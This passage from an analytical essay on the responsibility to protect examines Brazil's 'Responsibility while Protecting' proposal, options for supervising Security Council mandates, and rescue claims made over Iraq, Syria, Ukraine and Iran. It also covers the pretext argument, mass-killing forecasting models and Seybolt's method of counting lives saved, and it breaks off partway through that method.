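In its note *Responsibility while Protecting*, which it also sent to the Secretary-General, Brazil (2011) accepted R2P and granted that governments might sometimes have to consider military action. But it warned of a growing perception that states might misuse the doctrine for other ends, such as regime change. It called for a careful analysis of the likely consequences before anyone considered force, and for R2P's three pillars to follow "a strict line of political subordination and chronological sequencing".

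The core of the note is a set of nine guidelines, reproduced in Kenkel's *Brazil and the Responsibility to Protect* (2015). The first is that prevention is the best policy. The second is that governments should be rigorous in trying to "exhaust all peaceful means" of protecting civilians. This is stricter than the Charter or ICISS, neither of which requires trying measures that would probably fail.

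The third guideline rules out unauthorized rescue by requiring that the Security Council or, in exceptional cases, the General Assembly under Uniting for Peace always authorize force. Celso Amorim, a former Brazilian foreign minister, had objected years earlier that ICISS left open the possibility that some countries would give themselves a right to intervene. The mention of the Assembly is bold because lawyers disagree about whether its recommendation can make force lawful.

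The next three guidelines govern how force is used. An authorization must have legal, operational and temporal limits, and those acting under it must follow its letter and spirit. Force must cause as little violence and instability as possible, and may "under no circumstance" do more harm than the Council authorized it to prevent. It must also be proportionate and limited to the Council's objectives.

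The note's provision on harm compares the harm done by force with the harm averted, so it already allows for the objection from Northern governments that a few casualties are acceptable if force prevents many more. The main difficulty is measuring the harm averted, which Kuperman and his critics still could not agree on for Libya years after the war. The provision amounts to ICISS's test of reasonable prospects when applied before a vote, but using it to judge interveners afterwards would make their guilt depend on a guess about what would have happened without the intervention.

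The last three guidelines concern supervision. All the guidelines apply until a new resolution suspends the authorization. The Council needs "enhanced" procedures to monitor how states interpret and carry out its resolutions, and it must ensure that those it authorizes to use force are accountable.

These provisions address the problem in Libya most directly, but they do not solve it. If every authorization has a time limit, it can lapse without a vote. But the note also implies that an authorization lasts until the Council passes a new resolution, which any intervener with a permanent seat can veto. The Council would still supervise the intervention, and three of the states bombing Libya in 2011 had permanent seats. The note did not specify a time limit, a reporting schedule or a penalty.

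### The reception

Governments argued mostly about the sequence, which Western states rejected outright. The International Coalition for the Responsibility to Protect, a campaigning network, said that a fixed order would impede a timely response, and the Canadian scholar Jennifer Welsh and her colleagues wrote that force "cannot literally be the last option". In his report (United Nations 2012), the Secretary-General welcomed Brazil's initiative but refused to reserve coercion for cases in which everything else had failed. He called it irresponsible to wait for atrocities to escalate. The critics were right on this point. The Rwandan genocide lasted about a hundred days, and working through mediation and sanctions in strict order could easily have taken longer.

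By late 2012, Brazil had withdrawn its demand for "political subordination", according to the Igarapé Institute's *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect* (2013), a report on a conference in Brasilia. Brazil settled for "prudential sequencing", which allows exceptions.

Gareth Evans, the former co-chair of ICISS, backed the rest of the proposal. Evans (2012), in *Statement by Gareth Evans at the February 2012 UN General Assembly*, singled out the criteria for the Council to consider before it authorizes force and the mechanism for all its members to scrutinize how states then use it. That August, Evans (2012), in *R2P and RWP After Libya and Syria*, reported the arguments that the United States, Britain and France made in their defense. They said that they could not have protected people house by house in Tripoli without overthrowing the regime, that nobody can run a campaign with a "1,000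 mile screwdriver", and that a more limited operation would have lasted longer and killed more civilians.

Evans thought these arguments had force, but he complained that, as he understood it, the three governments had resisted any debate on them in the Council and had never given other members enough information to judge them. Evans had helped create the doctrine and wanted to rescue it, so he had reason to present the quarrel as one about procedure, which is easier to repair than a quarrel about regime change. Still, his account fits what India and China said on the night of the vote, when they complained of unanswered questions and too little information.

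He described the three powers' first reaction to Brazil as dismissive, though he thought it was softening. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reported that some opponents suspected a ploy by states aligned with China and Russia to obstruct intervention. Developing countries were divided. Kenkel calls their initial response cool, while the Igarapé Institute reports that several welcomed the note because it preserved sovereignty. EuroMed Rights' *GA focuses on Syria and Security Council reform* reports that nearly half the states that spoke in the Assembly's 2012 dialogue on R2P welcomed the note. Russia called it timely, which probably did little to reassure Western governments. Most states accepted the idea of better monitoring, perhaps because the note did not specify what form it should take.

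In March 2012 Ruan Zongze, vice-president of the Chinese foreign ministry's think tank, proposed a Chinese version, "responsible protection", in China Daily's *UN-authorized humanitarian intervention should seek to protect innocent civilians* (2012). Like Brazil, he wanted the UN to monitor interveners and hold them to account. Two of his six points went further than Brazil's guidelines, requiring that protection not aim to overthrow a government and that the country receive sustained help with reconstruction afterwards. Beijing never formally adopted the idea, but Sustainable Security's *China and the Responsibility to Protect* (2016) describes it as "semi-official" because the government implicitly endorsed it.

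Stuenkel (2015), in *Responsible Protection*, finds it remarkable that China, a permanent member that might one day intervene abroad itself, would propose such supervision. This may give China too much credit, because its veto would protect it from the Council's supervision, as the Western members' vetoes protect them. The proposal differs most clearly from ICISS in its rule against overthrowing governments. ICISS rejected regime change as an aim but accepted that interveners might have to disable a regime. Applied strictly, China's rule would have prohibited Tanzania's removal of Amin.

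Brazil soon stopped pressing its proposal. According to the Igarapé Institute, it had no strategy for promoting the note after the launch, and Kenkel says its diplomats were unprepared for resistance, particularly from the South. Thorsten Benner, whom Kenkel quotes, thinks Brazil's leaders saw immediate political harm and only distant, uncertain benefits. Foreign minister Antonio Patriota, the proposal's main sponsor, lost his post in 2013 in a scandal over a Bolivian senator's escape to Brazil, and Rousseff had little interest in foreign policy. In a 2014 debate Brazil still asked for the idea to be included in R2P's ten-year review, but it did not write the more detailed paper that supporters had hoped for.

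### Who could have stopped NATO?

An expiry date is the simplest way to put Brazil's guidelines into practice. Suppose resolution 1973 had lasted 90 days. The campaign would have needed a new vote in mid-June, and Russia or China could have ended it with a veto. Renewal would also have required nine votes. The resolution had passed with ten, so losing two would have ended the campaign as well, and South Africa, which had voted for it, was already complaining. A 90-day limit was practical, since NATO gave its own operation 90-day terms and renewed them twice.

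A deadline would probably have forced the three Western powers to bargain, for example by taking the African Union's ceasefire plan more seriously. But Gaddafi would also have known the date and could have tried to hold out until it passed. If the Council had then refused to renew, his army might have returned to Misrata, where the rebels had broken the siege only in May. An expiry date gives a permanent member that sympathizes with the killers a second chance to block protection. But, as Galbraith argues, a doubtful member is less likely to veto the permission at the start if it knows the permission will expire.

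Galbraith prefers the more flexible "trigger termination", a clause that lets someone other than the Council end a resolution. Its drafters have to settle who can invoke it, on what grounds, and how soon it takes effect. The Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme lifted UN sanctions and included such a clause. Any party to the nuclear deal could notify the Council that it believed another party was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025. The sanctions returned the following month, although Iran, Russia and China denied that the move was valid.

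In Libya, a clause that any two permanent members could invoke would have let Russia and China stop the campaign. The United States, Britain and France would have been very unlikely to agree to it. Galbraith expects that states with a permissive view of the law on force would rather intervene without a resolution than accept a clause so easy to invoke. The three might have accepted a clause that needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes, with no veto. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa would then have needed four more votes, and they probably would not have found them while Gaddafi was still fighting. Galbraith also sees a risk that interveners who receive notice that their permission is ending will escalate to finish before it does.

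Another remedy would be to bar interveners from voting on their own mandate. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) notes that, since Russia vetoed resolutions on its war in Ukraine, many governments have called on the Council to revive the Charter's neglected rule that parties to a dispute must abstain. But that rule does not cover votes under Chapter VII, and extending it would require a Charter amendment, which the permanent members can block.

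Evans asked only that interveners report regularly to the Council on how they were interpreting their mandate, and that the Council debate whether to continue or change it. Resolution 1973 already required participating states to inform the Secretary-General of the measures they took, and required him to pass this information on to the Council. It did not require those states to explain why arming rebels or bombing ahead of a rebel advance protected civilians. Having to explain this would have embarrassed the interveners in the summer and might have restrained them at Sirte in the autumn, but a report gives nobody the power to stop a war. Participants at the Brasilia conference also doubted that anyone could closely supervise a military operation while it was under way.

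Interveners are also likely to report favorably on their own conduct, which is a reason to have an independent monitor. Richard Illingworth, a researcher on R2P, proposes a commission of independent experts that would review how states carry out the doctrine, identify manifest failures and recommend responses. The UN inquiry into NATO's strikes on Libya was independent, but it reported only after the war. A monitor that reported monthly and could also consider whether the strikes still served the mandate would have given doubtful members better evidence. It would have been most useful if the mandate had also had an expiry date, because those members could then have acted on its findings.

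A court would be the most impartial judge of a mandate's limits, but also the slowest. In 1992, when Libya took its dispute with the United States over the Lockerbie airliner bombing to the International Court of Justice, Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen asked what limits the Security Council's powers have and who besides the Council could determine them. The Court never gave a final answer, because the parties dropped the case in 2003. European judges have had more effect on sanctions. In the 2008 *Kadi* case, the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's freezing of a Saudi businessman's assets under a UN sanctions list because he had had no fair chance to contest it. The Security Council later improved its procedures.

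It is hard to imagine a judge halting an air campaign in the same way, and the war in Libya lasted only seven months. The General Assembly could have asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what resolution 1973 allowed, and no state could have vetoed the request. The opinion would probably have come too late to affect the fighting in Sirte, but it would have helped the Council judge how carefully to word its next mandate. The Council had already limited the accountability of individual soldiers and officials before the bombing began. When it referred Libya to the International Criminal Court in resolution 1970, it exempted foreign personnel from states outside the Court's treaty, such as the United States, for acts in operations that the Council authorized.

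### What the Council has done since

Since 2011 the Council has often set end dates and required reports when authorizing force, but it was already doing so before Brazil's note. The French-led operation in Rwanda in 1994 had a two-month limit. In 2012 the Council authorized an African-led force in Mali for an initial year, and in 2023 it authorized a Kenyan-led force in Haiti for a year. In both countries the authorities wanted help, so the interveners were not fighting the government and had less reason to resist supervision.

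Would-be interveners still dislike having to renew their mandates. In 2025 a former American official urged the Council to give a planned international administration and force in Gaza a "one-time-only authorization" (Atlantic Council's *How a UN Security Council resolution could help end the war*). The US-drafted resolution that the Council adopted that November runs until the end of 2027 and calls for a report every six months. These are real limits, although two years is more than three times as long as the whole Libyan campaign.

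The Council has not adopted criteria for authorizing force, created a standing monitor or accepted review by a court. The Iranian clause concerned sanctions, and no mandate for force has included a similar one. The Council has not again authorized force to protect people from a functioning government that objected, so the Western powers have not had to decide whether to accept an expiry date on such a mandate.

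## Rescue as a justification for war in Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Iran

The Security Council did not authorize the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Western strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 or the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026. Each time, the governments involved or their supporters spoke of rescuing people. Critics cite such claims as evidence that states with other aims would use any permission to rescue. The four cases do not support this argument equally, partly because only Britain, over Syria, gave rescue as its legal justification for using force.

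### Iraq, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments argued mainly that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and was defying the Security Council's resolutions about them. They also spoke of his cruelty, but on 7 March 2003 Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised Tony Blair that he knew of no reason why humanitarian intervention would be an appropriate legal basis. In May the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told an interviewer that the Iraqis' suffering was a reason to help them, but not by itself a reason to risk American lives on such a scale.

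By January 2004 nobody had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Kenneth Roth, who ran Human Rights Watch, observed in *War in Iraq* (2004) that the American government had begun to cite Saddam's tyranny as a main justification for the war. Human Rights Watch normally takes no position on whether states should go to war, but it makes an exception for rescue from mass slaughter, and Roth applied its test for that exception to Iraq.

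| Human Rights Watch's test | Roth's finding on Iraq |
|---|---|
| Threshold: mass slaughter is under way or imminent | Not met |
| Force is the last reasonable option | Not met |
| The main purpose is humanitarian | Not met |
| The means respect human rights and the laws of war | Largely met, with serious exceptions |
| Force is likely to do more good than harm | Probably met, on what was known in March 2003 |
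| The Council or a similar body approves (preferred, but not required in an emergency) | Not met, and there was no emergency |

Human Rights Watch estimated that Saddam's government had murdered or "disappeared" about a quarter of a million Iraqis in 25 years, including some 100,000 Kurds in 1988, when Roth thought a rescue would have been justified. By 2003 the killing had ebbed and nobody had evidence that the government was preparing more on that scale, so the invasion did not meet the threshold for humanitarian intervention. Past atrocities were a reason to prosecute Saddam, but no government had agreed to attempt this when Human Rights Watch asked in the 1990s.

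To assess whether the war's main purpose was humanitarian, Roth relied on how the Americans had planned the occupation. The army's chief of staff had predicted that it would require several hundred thousand troops. The Pentagon sent about 150,000, few of them trained in policing, and looting followed. A government that had gone to war mainly to help the Iraqis would presumably have prepared to keep order.

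Some defenders of intervention accept a lower threshold. Fernando Tesón, whose definition of permissible intervention covers ending tyranny, defended the invasion of Iraq on humanitarian grounds. But war itself kills people, and the fewer people a tyrant is killing, the fewer deaths a war can prevent. Hundreds of thousands of people died in Iraq after 2003, far more than Saddam's government had been killing in the years just before.

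### Syria, 2013 to 2018

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people on the eastern edge of Damascus. Britain asked the Security Council to authorize force to prevent further attacks. In *Chemical weapon use by Syrian regime* (2013), the UK government claimed that if the Council were blocked, international law would still permit Britain to act under three conditions: generally accepted evidence of extreme distress, no practicable alternative to force, and force strictly limited to relief. It restated these conditions in 2018.

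The government said Syria would clearly meet all three, because no practicable alternative to force would remain after another veto. The House of Commons voted against military action the same day. Within weeks Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons, under American threats and Russian pressure. The agreement looks like an alternative to force, although it depended on the threat of force and Syria did not fully carry it out.

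In April 2017 the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after another chemical attack. On 14 April 2018 American, British and French forces struck chemical weapons sites, a week after an attack in Douma that killed up to 75 people. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018) applied the same three conditions. It cited more than 400,000 deaths in the whole war as evidence of extreme distress. To show that the force was limited, it said that the strikes were directed only at suffering caused by chemical weapons, but the three chemical attacks it listed had killed roughly 950 people, a small fraction of the deaths it cited to establish the emergency.

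The condition that evidence be generally accepted also caused difficulty. Few governments doubted that Syrians were in extreme distress, but Russia denied that Syria had used chemical weapons in Douma, and the missiles struck before international inspectors had reached the site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later blamed the Syrian air force. Britain appears to have been right about the facts, but it acted before they were generally accepted.

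The conditions also leave the intervener much discretion. In the UK government's *PM statement on Syria* (2018), Theresa May told Parliament that Britain had used the same criteria over Kosovo. "Strictly limited" force can therefore mean one night of missiles, as in Syria, or 78 days of bombing, as in Kosovo.

In *UK Government's Legal Position on Syria Strike* (2018), the lawyer Dapo Akande concluded that Britain had misstated the law. Few governments share Britain's view. In *The Myth of Humanitarian Intervention*, Heller counts only Britain and Denmark as having specifically endorsed a right of unauthorized rescue, and more than 140 states as having condemned it. His count seems to leave out Belgium's argument over Kosovo.

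Heller also doubts that the strikes were humanitarian. Donald Trump called deterring chemical weapons a vital American security interest, and France emphasized the ban on those weapons. After the 2017 strike, Heller pointed out on Opinio Juris that chemical weapons had killed perhaps 2,000 civilians and conventional weapons hundreds of thousands. He argues that a government that cared mainly about Syrians would have done much more. But a larger operation would have risked a wider war with Russia, and critics would have called it regime change, as they did in Libya. The better criticism is that the strikes protected few people even from chemical weapons, which Syria kept using.

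### Ukraine, 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin said the purpose was to protect people in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, who had suffered eight years of "genocide" by Ukraine's government. In the same speech he invoked self-defence under Article 51 and complained about NATO's wars in Yugoslavia and Libya. Fighting between Ukraine and Russian-backed separatists had killed thousands of civilians on both sides of the front line since 2014. Most had died in the first two years, and international monitors had found nothing resembling a campaign to destroy a people.

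Ukraine took the accusation to the International Court of Justice, arguing that Russia had invented a genocide and used the Genocide Convention as a pretext for invasion. In March 2022 the Court provisionally ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. It said it had seen no evidence for the allegation and doubted that the Convention authorizes a state to use force in another state's territory to prevent or punish a genocide. Russia ignored the order. It told the Court that its legal ground was self-defence and that the Convention was irrelevant. India had likewise changed its justification from rescue to self-defence in 1971, although the massacres in East Pakistan were real.

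In February 2024 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the invasion, because even if Russia had falsely accused Ukraine of genocide and invaded on that basis, this would not in itself breach the Genocide Convention. It kept Ukraine's request for a declaration that Ukraine had not committed genocide in the Donbas, and it later agreed to hear Russia's counter-claims that Ukraine had. It has not given a final judgment on either. The Court may therefore clear Ukraine of the charge without ruling, in this case, on whether the invasion was lawful.

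### Iran, 2026

Protests spread across Iran in late December 2025, and in January 2026 the security forces killed an uncertain number of protesters. The Jakarta Post reported that Amnesty International's estimate ranges from 5,000 to 20,000 or more. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, admitted to "thousands", and an American congressman spoke of about 50,000. Trump promised in January that the United States would come to the protesters' rescue if the government killed them, and later told them that help was on its way.

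The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after nuclear talks that the United States and Iran had agreed to continue. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a critic's account, reports that the strikes killed Khamenei and that the United States had not asked the Council for authorization. American officials mainly claimed self-defence. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the aim was to remove an "existential threat". Trump also told Iranians that the hour of their freedom was at hand and urged them to take over their government. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, called the war a humanitarian intervention.

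James Pattison, in *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*, argues that the war in Iran was not a rescue. Like Bellamy, he judges intentions rather than motives, and he infers them from what an intervener says, how it acts, and how it has behaved abroad before. He says that the talk of liberation was inconsistent and that nobody had a plausible plan for how bombing would produce a better government. Early reports of a strike on a girls' school in Minab also did not suggest much care for civilians. Pattison puts the death toll at 165, while the Center for International Policy reports that nearly a hundred children were killed. He also cites Israel's record in Lebanon and Trump's dismantling of humanitarian aid. He finds the claim of rescue even weaker than it was for Iraq, where the United States at least accepted some duty to stay and repair the damage it had done.

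He adds that diplomacy was starting to work, so force was not the last resort. This answers the nuclear justification well but the humanitarian claim less well, since the talks were about Iran's nuclear programme, and a deal that lifted sanctions might have strengthened the government that had shot the protesters. Timing is a more serious problem for the humanitarian claim, because the worst of the killing took place in January and the bombing began at the end of February. Unless the government was preparing another massacre, the attack would fail Roth's threshold, as the invasion of Iraq did.

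The philosopher Peter Singer and Savita Pawnday, who directs the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, reply to the *New York Times* essay that linked this war to Annan's Rwandan question. They deny that R2P opened the way for the war and point out that the doctrine covers four crimes, not repression in general. They grant that the killings in January should perhaps have compelled a strong international response. But they think the main failure since Libya has been too little collective action against atrocities, as in Sudan and Myanmar, rather than too much intervention.

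The record mostly supports Pawnday, though they have a stake in defending R2P. The summit text requires a decision by the Council, and the Americans, who had attacked R2P in the General Assembly months earlier, neither sought one nor relied on the doctrine. The response of sympathetic governments also gives little support to the more modest charge that two decades of saying sovereignty depends on how a government treats its people made it easier to accept an attack on a murderous one. Australia's prime minister backed the strikes as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon rather than as a rescue, and France, Germany and Britain urged Iran to negotiate.

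### The pretext argument

These wars matter to the law because of an old argument against permitting unauthorized rescue, which has four steps:

1. The law permits states to rescue people without the Council's authorization, and each state judges for itself whether the conditions are met.
2. States that want territory, influence or a friendlier neighbour claim to be rescuing people, because the claim makes their wars look lawful and attracts support.
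3. Other governments cannot easily tell these claims from sincere ones.
4. The permission therefore produces more wars of ambition, and they do more harm than the additional rescues do good.

In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended war on behalf of another ruler's oppressed subjects. He acknowledged that evil men could abuse this right but argued that it existed nonetheless. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel objected in 1758 that Grotius had given the ambitious "numberless pretexts". Hitler claimed to be protecting persecuted Germans when he demanded part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. In 1986 Britain's Foreign Office argued that the scope for abuse weighed strongly against creating a right of humanitarian intervention, a view it later dropped.

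The third step combines the question of whether a government is massacring people with the question of what the interveners want. Outsiders can often check the first, as they could in Ukraine, where the claim failed. In Iraq, Syria and Iran the crimes were real, and the dispute was over what the interveners wanted, which is much harder to establish. Heller notes that stated reasons can mislead in both directions, because a conqueror has reason to plead rescue and a sincere rescuer has reason to plead self-defence, which the law recognizes. Pattison's three signs help, but two of them become clear mainly after the war has begun.

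Narrow conditions are one way to limit abuse. In *Humanitarian Intervention*, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the American State Department, asks whether the world can accept repeated unauthorized rescues without formal legal justification. He would treat rescue as a defence against the charge of illegal force. According to Trapp (2017), in *Unauthorized Military Interventions for the Public Good*, Koh's defence applies only when a crisis would probably soon create an imminent threat to the intervening states themselves. Trapp objects that this excludes victims whose suffering threatens nobody abroad, and lets the intervener base the amount of force on the danger to itself. She would start from the victims' interests instead, but she doubts that governments could apply even her rule fairly, because they answer to voters who care about their own soldiers' deaths. That pushes even governments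 that sincerely intend a rescue towards bombing from the air, which is safer for their troops and often worse for the people below.

The second and fourth steps assume that a legal permission would change what states do. Iraq, Ukraine and Iran fit this assumption poorly, because all three wars happened despite a rule that forbids them, and the invaders had other justifications ready. Defenders of the ban can reply that nobody sees the wars it has prevented, and that a clear rule made it easier for most governments to condemn Russia without first arguing about its motives.

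### Goodman's reply

In *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, Ryan Goodman (2006) disputes this step of the argument, contending that legalizing unauthorized rescue might well discourage wars with ulterior motives. Leaders must justify a war to voters, officials and allies, and the justification they choose can shape what those people expect and who gains influence over policy. A leader who claims to be rescuing people makes the dispute about how another government treats its people, and can also come to believe that pretext.

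Goodman then cites a study of disputes from 1816 to 1992. Disputes between a major and a minor power had a probability of about 0.48 of escalating to war if they concerned territory, but only 0.12 if they concerned the other state's government. If an ambitious leader argues about human rights instead of land, the dispute may be easier to settle.

But territorial disputes probably escalate because the parties want the territory, and a different justification would not make them want it less. Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine as a rescue and, seven months later, declared four Ukrainian provinces its own. A leader who punishes critics of a war also has little reason to fear that his public will hold him to his stated purpose. None of the studies Goodman uses was designed to test the pretext argument, and he calls his inferences from them speculative.

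Iraq offers Goodman some support. Polls before the invasion found that only small minorities of Americans would have favoured it in order to save Iraqis or spread democracy. If George W. Bush had had to justify the war as a rescue alone, he might have struggled to win support for it. But a legal exception for rescue would not require states to rely on it. Jane Stromseth, another American lawyer, argued that it would give states determined to use force one more legal theory to choose from. Goodman's mechanism seems most likely to work if a state has to commit itself publicly and early to rescue as its only justification.

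### Do unauthorized interveners rescue anyone?

A permission that did not encourage abuse would still be worth little if states never used it well, and Heller argues that they hardly ever do. He cites Andreas Krieg's study of nine interventions between 1991 and 2003, which found only three to be primarily humanitarian: northern Iraq, Somalia and East Timor. The Security Council had authorized the last two. In northern Iraq in 1991, American, British and French forces protected Kurds who had fled Saddam's army into the mountains, but Heller suspects that they acted largely to spare Turkey the refugees.

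He also thinks that interventions almost always make matters worse. His evidence includes the expulsions from Kosovo, the collapse of Libya and at least 12,000 civilian deaths in Syria after the strikes of April 2018. The Syrian figure shows that the strikes did little to protect civilians, but it is poor evidence that they caused harm. They did not try to stop the conventional war, so most of those people would presumably have died anyway.

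Heller's two findings are hard to reconcile. He counts the interventions by India, Vietnam and Tanzania in the 1970s as the most successful, then sets them aside because they were not mainly humanitarian. That leaves roughly one genuine unauthorized rescue from which to judge whether such rescues work. He faults it for not solving the Kurdish problem, which is a high standard for an operation that allowed people dying of cold on a mountainside to go home. If success is measured by the number of people saved, the 1970s cases suggest that states acting mainly in their own interest can succeed. Heller's evidence on motives is stronger, and it gives good reason to distrust what interveners say about themselves.

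### What evidence would help

The pretext argument would be stronger if government papers showed that leaders had held back from a war because they lacked a legal basis, or that a claim of rescue had won them votes and allies they would not otherwise have had. Iraq offers limited support, since the humanitarian case became prominent only after the invasion. Libya is better evidence that states will stretch a permission once they have it, although there the UN Security Council had granted the permission.

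Goodman needs examples of leaders who justified a war as rescue and then narrowed or ended it because their audience held them to that justification. He also needs a comparison of disputes with similar stakes but different justifications. When he wrote, the standard data had no category for rescue, and researchers had coded Kosovo mainly as a dispute over foreign policy. The 2018 strikes on Syria allow a small comparison of this kind. Britain claimed a right of humanitarian intervention and its two partners gave other reasons, but all three stopped after one night, so the British justification probably did little to limit the strikes.

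To test Heller's claim about results, researchers would have to compare interventions with similar crises in which nobody intervened, which is difficult with so few cases.

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act is the closest thing to a working legal permission for rescue, and no government has used it as cover for a war of its own. But it requires a two-thirds vote by heads of state, so its record doesn't show whether states would misuse a permission that each could grant itself, which is what the pretext argument predicts.

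## Warnings, lives saved and side effects across the cases

Heller's claim that interventions almost always make matters worse is hard to test against a single war, so the table compares the main cases. For each case, it lists the motive that the evidence points to, which often differs from the one the intervener announced.

| Case | Council authorization | Evidence beforehand | Main motive | Immediate result | Later result |
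|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Pakistan, 1971 | None | Strong, after eight months of killing | Mixed: refugees, outrage, weakening Pakistan | Killing ended | Refugees returned and India left |
| Cambodia, 1979 | None | Strong | Border security | Khmer Rouge fell | A decade of occupation and war |
| Uganda, 1979 | None | Strong, though the numbers were uncertain | Answering an attack | Amin fell | Mass killing under Obote |
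| Liberia, 1990 | Only support afterwards | Strong | Mixed: regional security, Nigerian interests | Slaughter in Monrovia ended | War resumed in 1992 |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Yes, with a narrow mandate | A specific warning, ignored | Supporting a peace agreement | Some 800,000 people died | Later mandates included protecting civilians |
| Srebrenica, 1995 | Yes | Attack visible for five days | Deterrence with few troops | At least 8,372 people died | As for Rwanda |
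| Kosovo, 1999 | None | Real repression, later exaggerated | Mixed: preventing another Bosnia, NATO's credibility | Mass killing and expulsion during the bombing | Albanians returned; about half the Serbs left |
| Iraq, 2003 | None | Past atrocities, no sign of new ones | Weapons and security | Saddam fell | Hundreds of thousands of deaths |
| Libya, 2011 | Yes | Real threats, exaggerated reports | Mixed: protection, removing Gaddafi | Advance on Benghazi stopped | Government fell; second civil war |
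| Syria, 2018 | None | Chemical attack, not yet inspected | Deterring chemical weapons | One night of strikes | The war went on |
| Ukraine, 2022 | None | None for the alleged genocide | Control of Ukraine | Full-scale war | Russia claimed four provinces |
| Iran, 2026 | None | Real killings, mostly over | Nuclear programme and security | Supreme leader killed | Too early to judge |

Authorized forces failed in Rwanda and Srebrenica, while several unauthorized invasions stopped mass killing. But these cases are famous because they went badly or caused controversy, so they cannot be used to estimate how often either kind of intervention succeeds. They do show that the evidence was best where the killing had gone on longest. A rescuer must either wait while people die to get evidence as good as India had in December 1971, or act early and rely on threats, informants and forecasts.

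### Warnings ignored and warnings inflated

The Rwandan informant's warning of January 1994 proved broadly right, but UN officials never passed it to the Council. In Kosovo and Libya, by contrast, governments exaggerated real dangers, making claims about Operation Horseshoe and about genocide in Libya that went well beyond the evidence. The exaggerations about Libya spread before the Council voted. The best-known ones about Kosovo came weeks after the bombing had begun, so they cannot have helped start NATO's war, though they may have helped NATO continue it.

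Ignoring a true warning of a massacre is easier to recognize as a mistake than acting on a false one. If governments ignore a true warning, there are graves, survivors and eventually an inquiry. If they act on a warning and none takes place, as in Benghazi after 19 March 2011, that outcome alone doesn't show whether the rescuers prevented a massacre or nobody had been going to commit one.

The officials who received Dallaire's cable had to answer to investigators who already knew what had followed. British ministers could claim that the Libyan campaign had saved lives, and no one could prove them wrong. Critics of intervention also have an advantage, because it is easier to identify the people a war kills than those it saves, most of whom never learn that they were saved. Captured orders can reduce the uncertainty, as Serb documents did for Srebrenica, and so can evidence of how the same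 troops behaved in towns they had already taken.

A rescuer needs to be more certain when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose an intervention will kill 1,000 people whether or not a massacre is coming, and will save 10,000 if one is. On average, it saves more people than it kills if the chance of a massacre is above one in ten. Dallaire's proposed raid on a cache of 135 weapons would have put few lives at risk, so the word of one informant who might have been lying was probably enough to justify it, but it would not have justified bombing Kigali. This calculation is only a starting point, because it ignores less harmful ways of preventing the massacre and the effects of the rescue on other conflicts.

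### How well can statistics predict mass killing?

A statistical model can estimate the risk of mass killing without relying on frightened informants or on ministers defending a war. The best-known public model belongs to the Early Warning Project of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works with researchers at Dartmouth College. It estimates the chance that a new mass killing will begin in each country within two years. The project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 noncombatants in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group.

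The model compares today's countries with those where mass killing later began, using about 30 characteristics such as population, infant mortality, recent coup attempts and political killings. According to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*, the December 2025 edition ranks 168 countries and places India fourth, with a 7.5 per cent chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026. By this estimate, a new mass killing is unlikely even in a country near the top of the list.

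The main difficulty is how rare these events are. Only about 1 per cent of countries see a new mass killing in a given year, so a model that always predicted none would be right 99 per cent of the time and useless. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* therefore reports other measures, for the version it used in 2020:

- Of 33 new mass killings since 1994, 21 (64 per cent) began in countries on the model's list of the 30 at highest risk. A list of 30 drawn at random from about 160 countries would catch roughly 19 per cent.
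- Given one case in which a mass killing began and one in which none did, the model gives the first a higher risk about 85 per cent of the time.
- If users treat a risk of 4 per cent or more as high, the model catches 71 per cent of new mass killings but raises about twenty false alarms for each one.

Most of this evidence comes from tests on past events. The Early Warning Project published its first forecast in 2015, and by 2020 only three new mass killings had begun, two of them in countries on its list. The project's *Methodology* says that updated results will follow but still gives a hit rate of about two in three.

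Better models would produce fewer false alarms but would not eliminate them. A hypothetical model might correctly flag 95 per cent of the countries where mass killing is about to begin and correctly clear 95 per cent of the others. If mass killing began in 1 per cent of 160 countries each year, the model would catch nearly all of the one or two new cases a year but wrongly flag about eight other countries.

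Twenty false alarms are tolerable if an alarm leads to a visit by diplomats or human rights monitors, but not if it leads to an invasion. The project intends its list as a starting point for further research, and warns that its risk factors are not necessarily causes. Iran ranked fifteenth in the December 2025 edition, and the next month its security forces killed thousands of protesters. That ranking was a good reason to watch Iran closely, but fourteen countries ranked above it. Correct warnings do not guarantee action either. Lawrence Woocher, the research director of the museum's genocide prevention centre, says that even where warnings were issued they "have simply not prompted enough early action".

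### Seybolt's count of lives saved

Armed humanitarian missions were considerably more common in the 1990s than ever before, as Valentino (2012), in *The Perils of Limited Humanitarian Intervention*, notes. Seybolt, in *Humanitarian Military Intervention*, a book from 2007, examined 17 of that decade's military operations in or around northern Iraq, Somalia, Bosnia, Rwanda, Kosovo and East Timor. He counts an operation as a success if people survived who would otherwise have died, and estimates their number in four steps:

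1. Find out what people were dying of, such as disease, hunger or direct attack.
2. Compare death rates before and after the soldiers arrived, and apply them to the whole population at risk.
3. Check whether the soldiers did anything that would have changed the rate. Clean water reduces deaths from diarrhoea, for example, but does not stop a militia.
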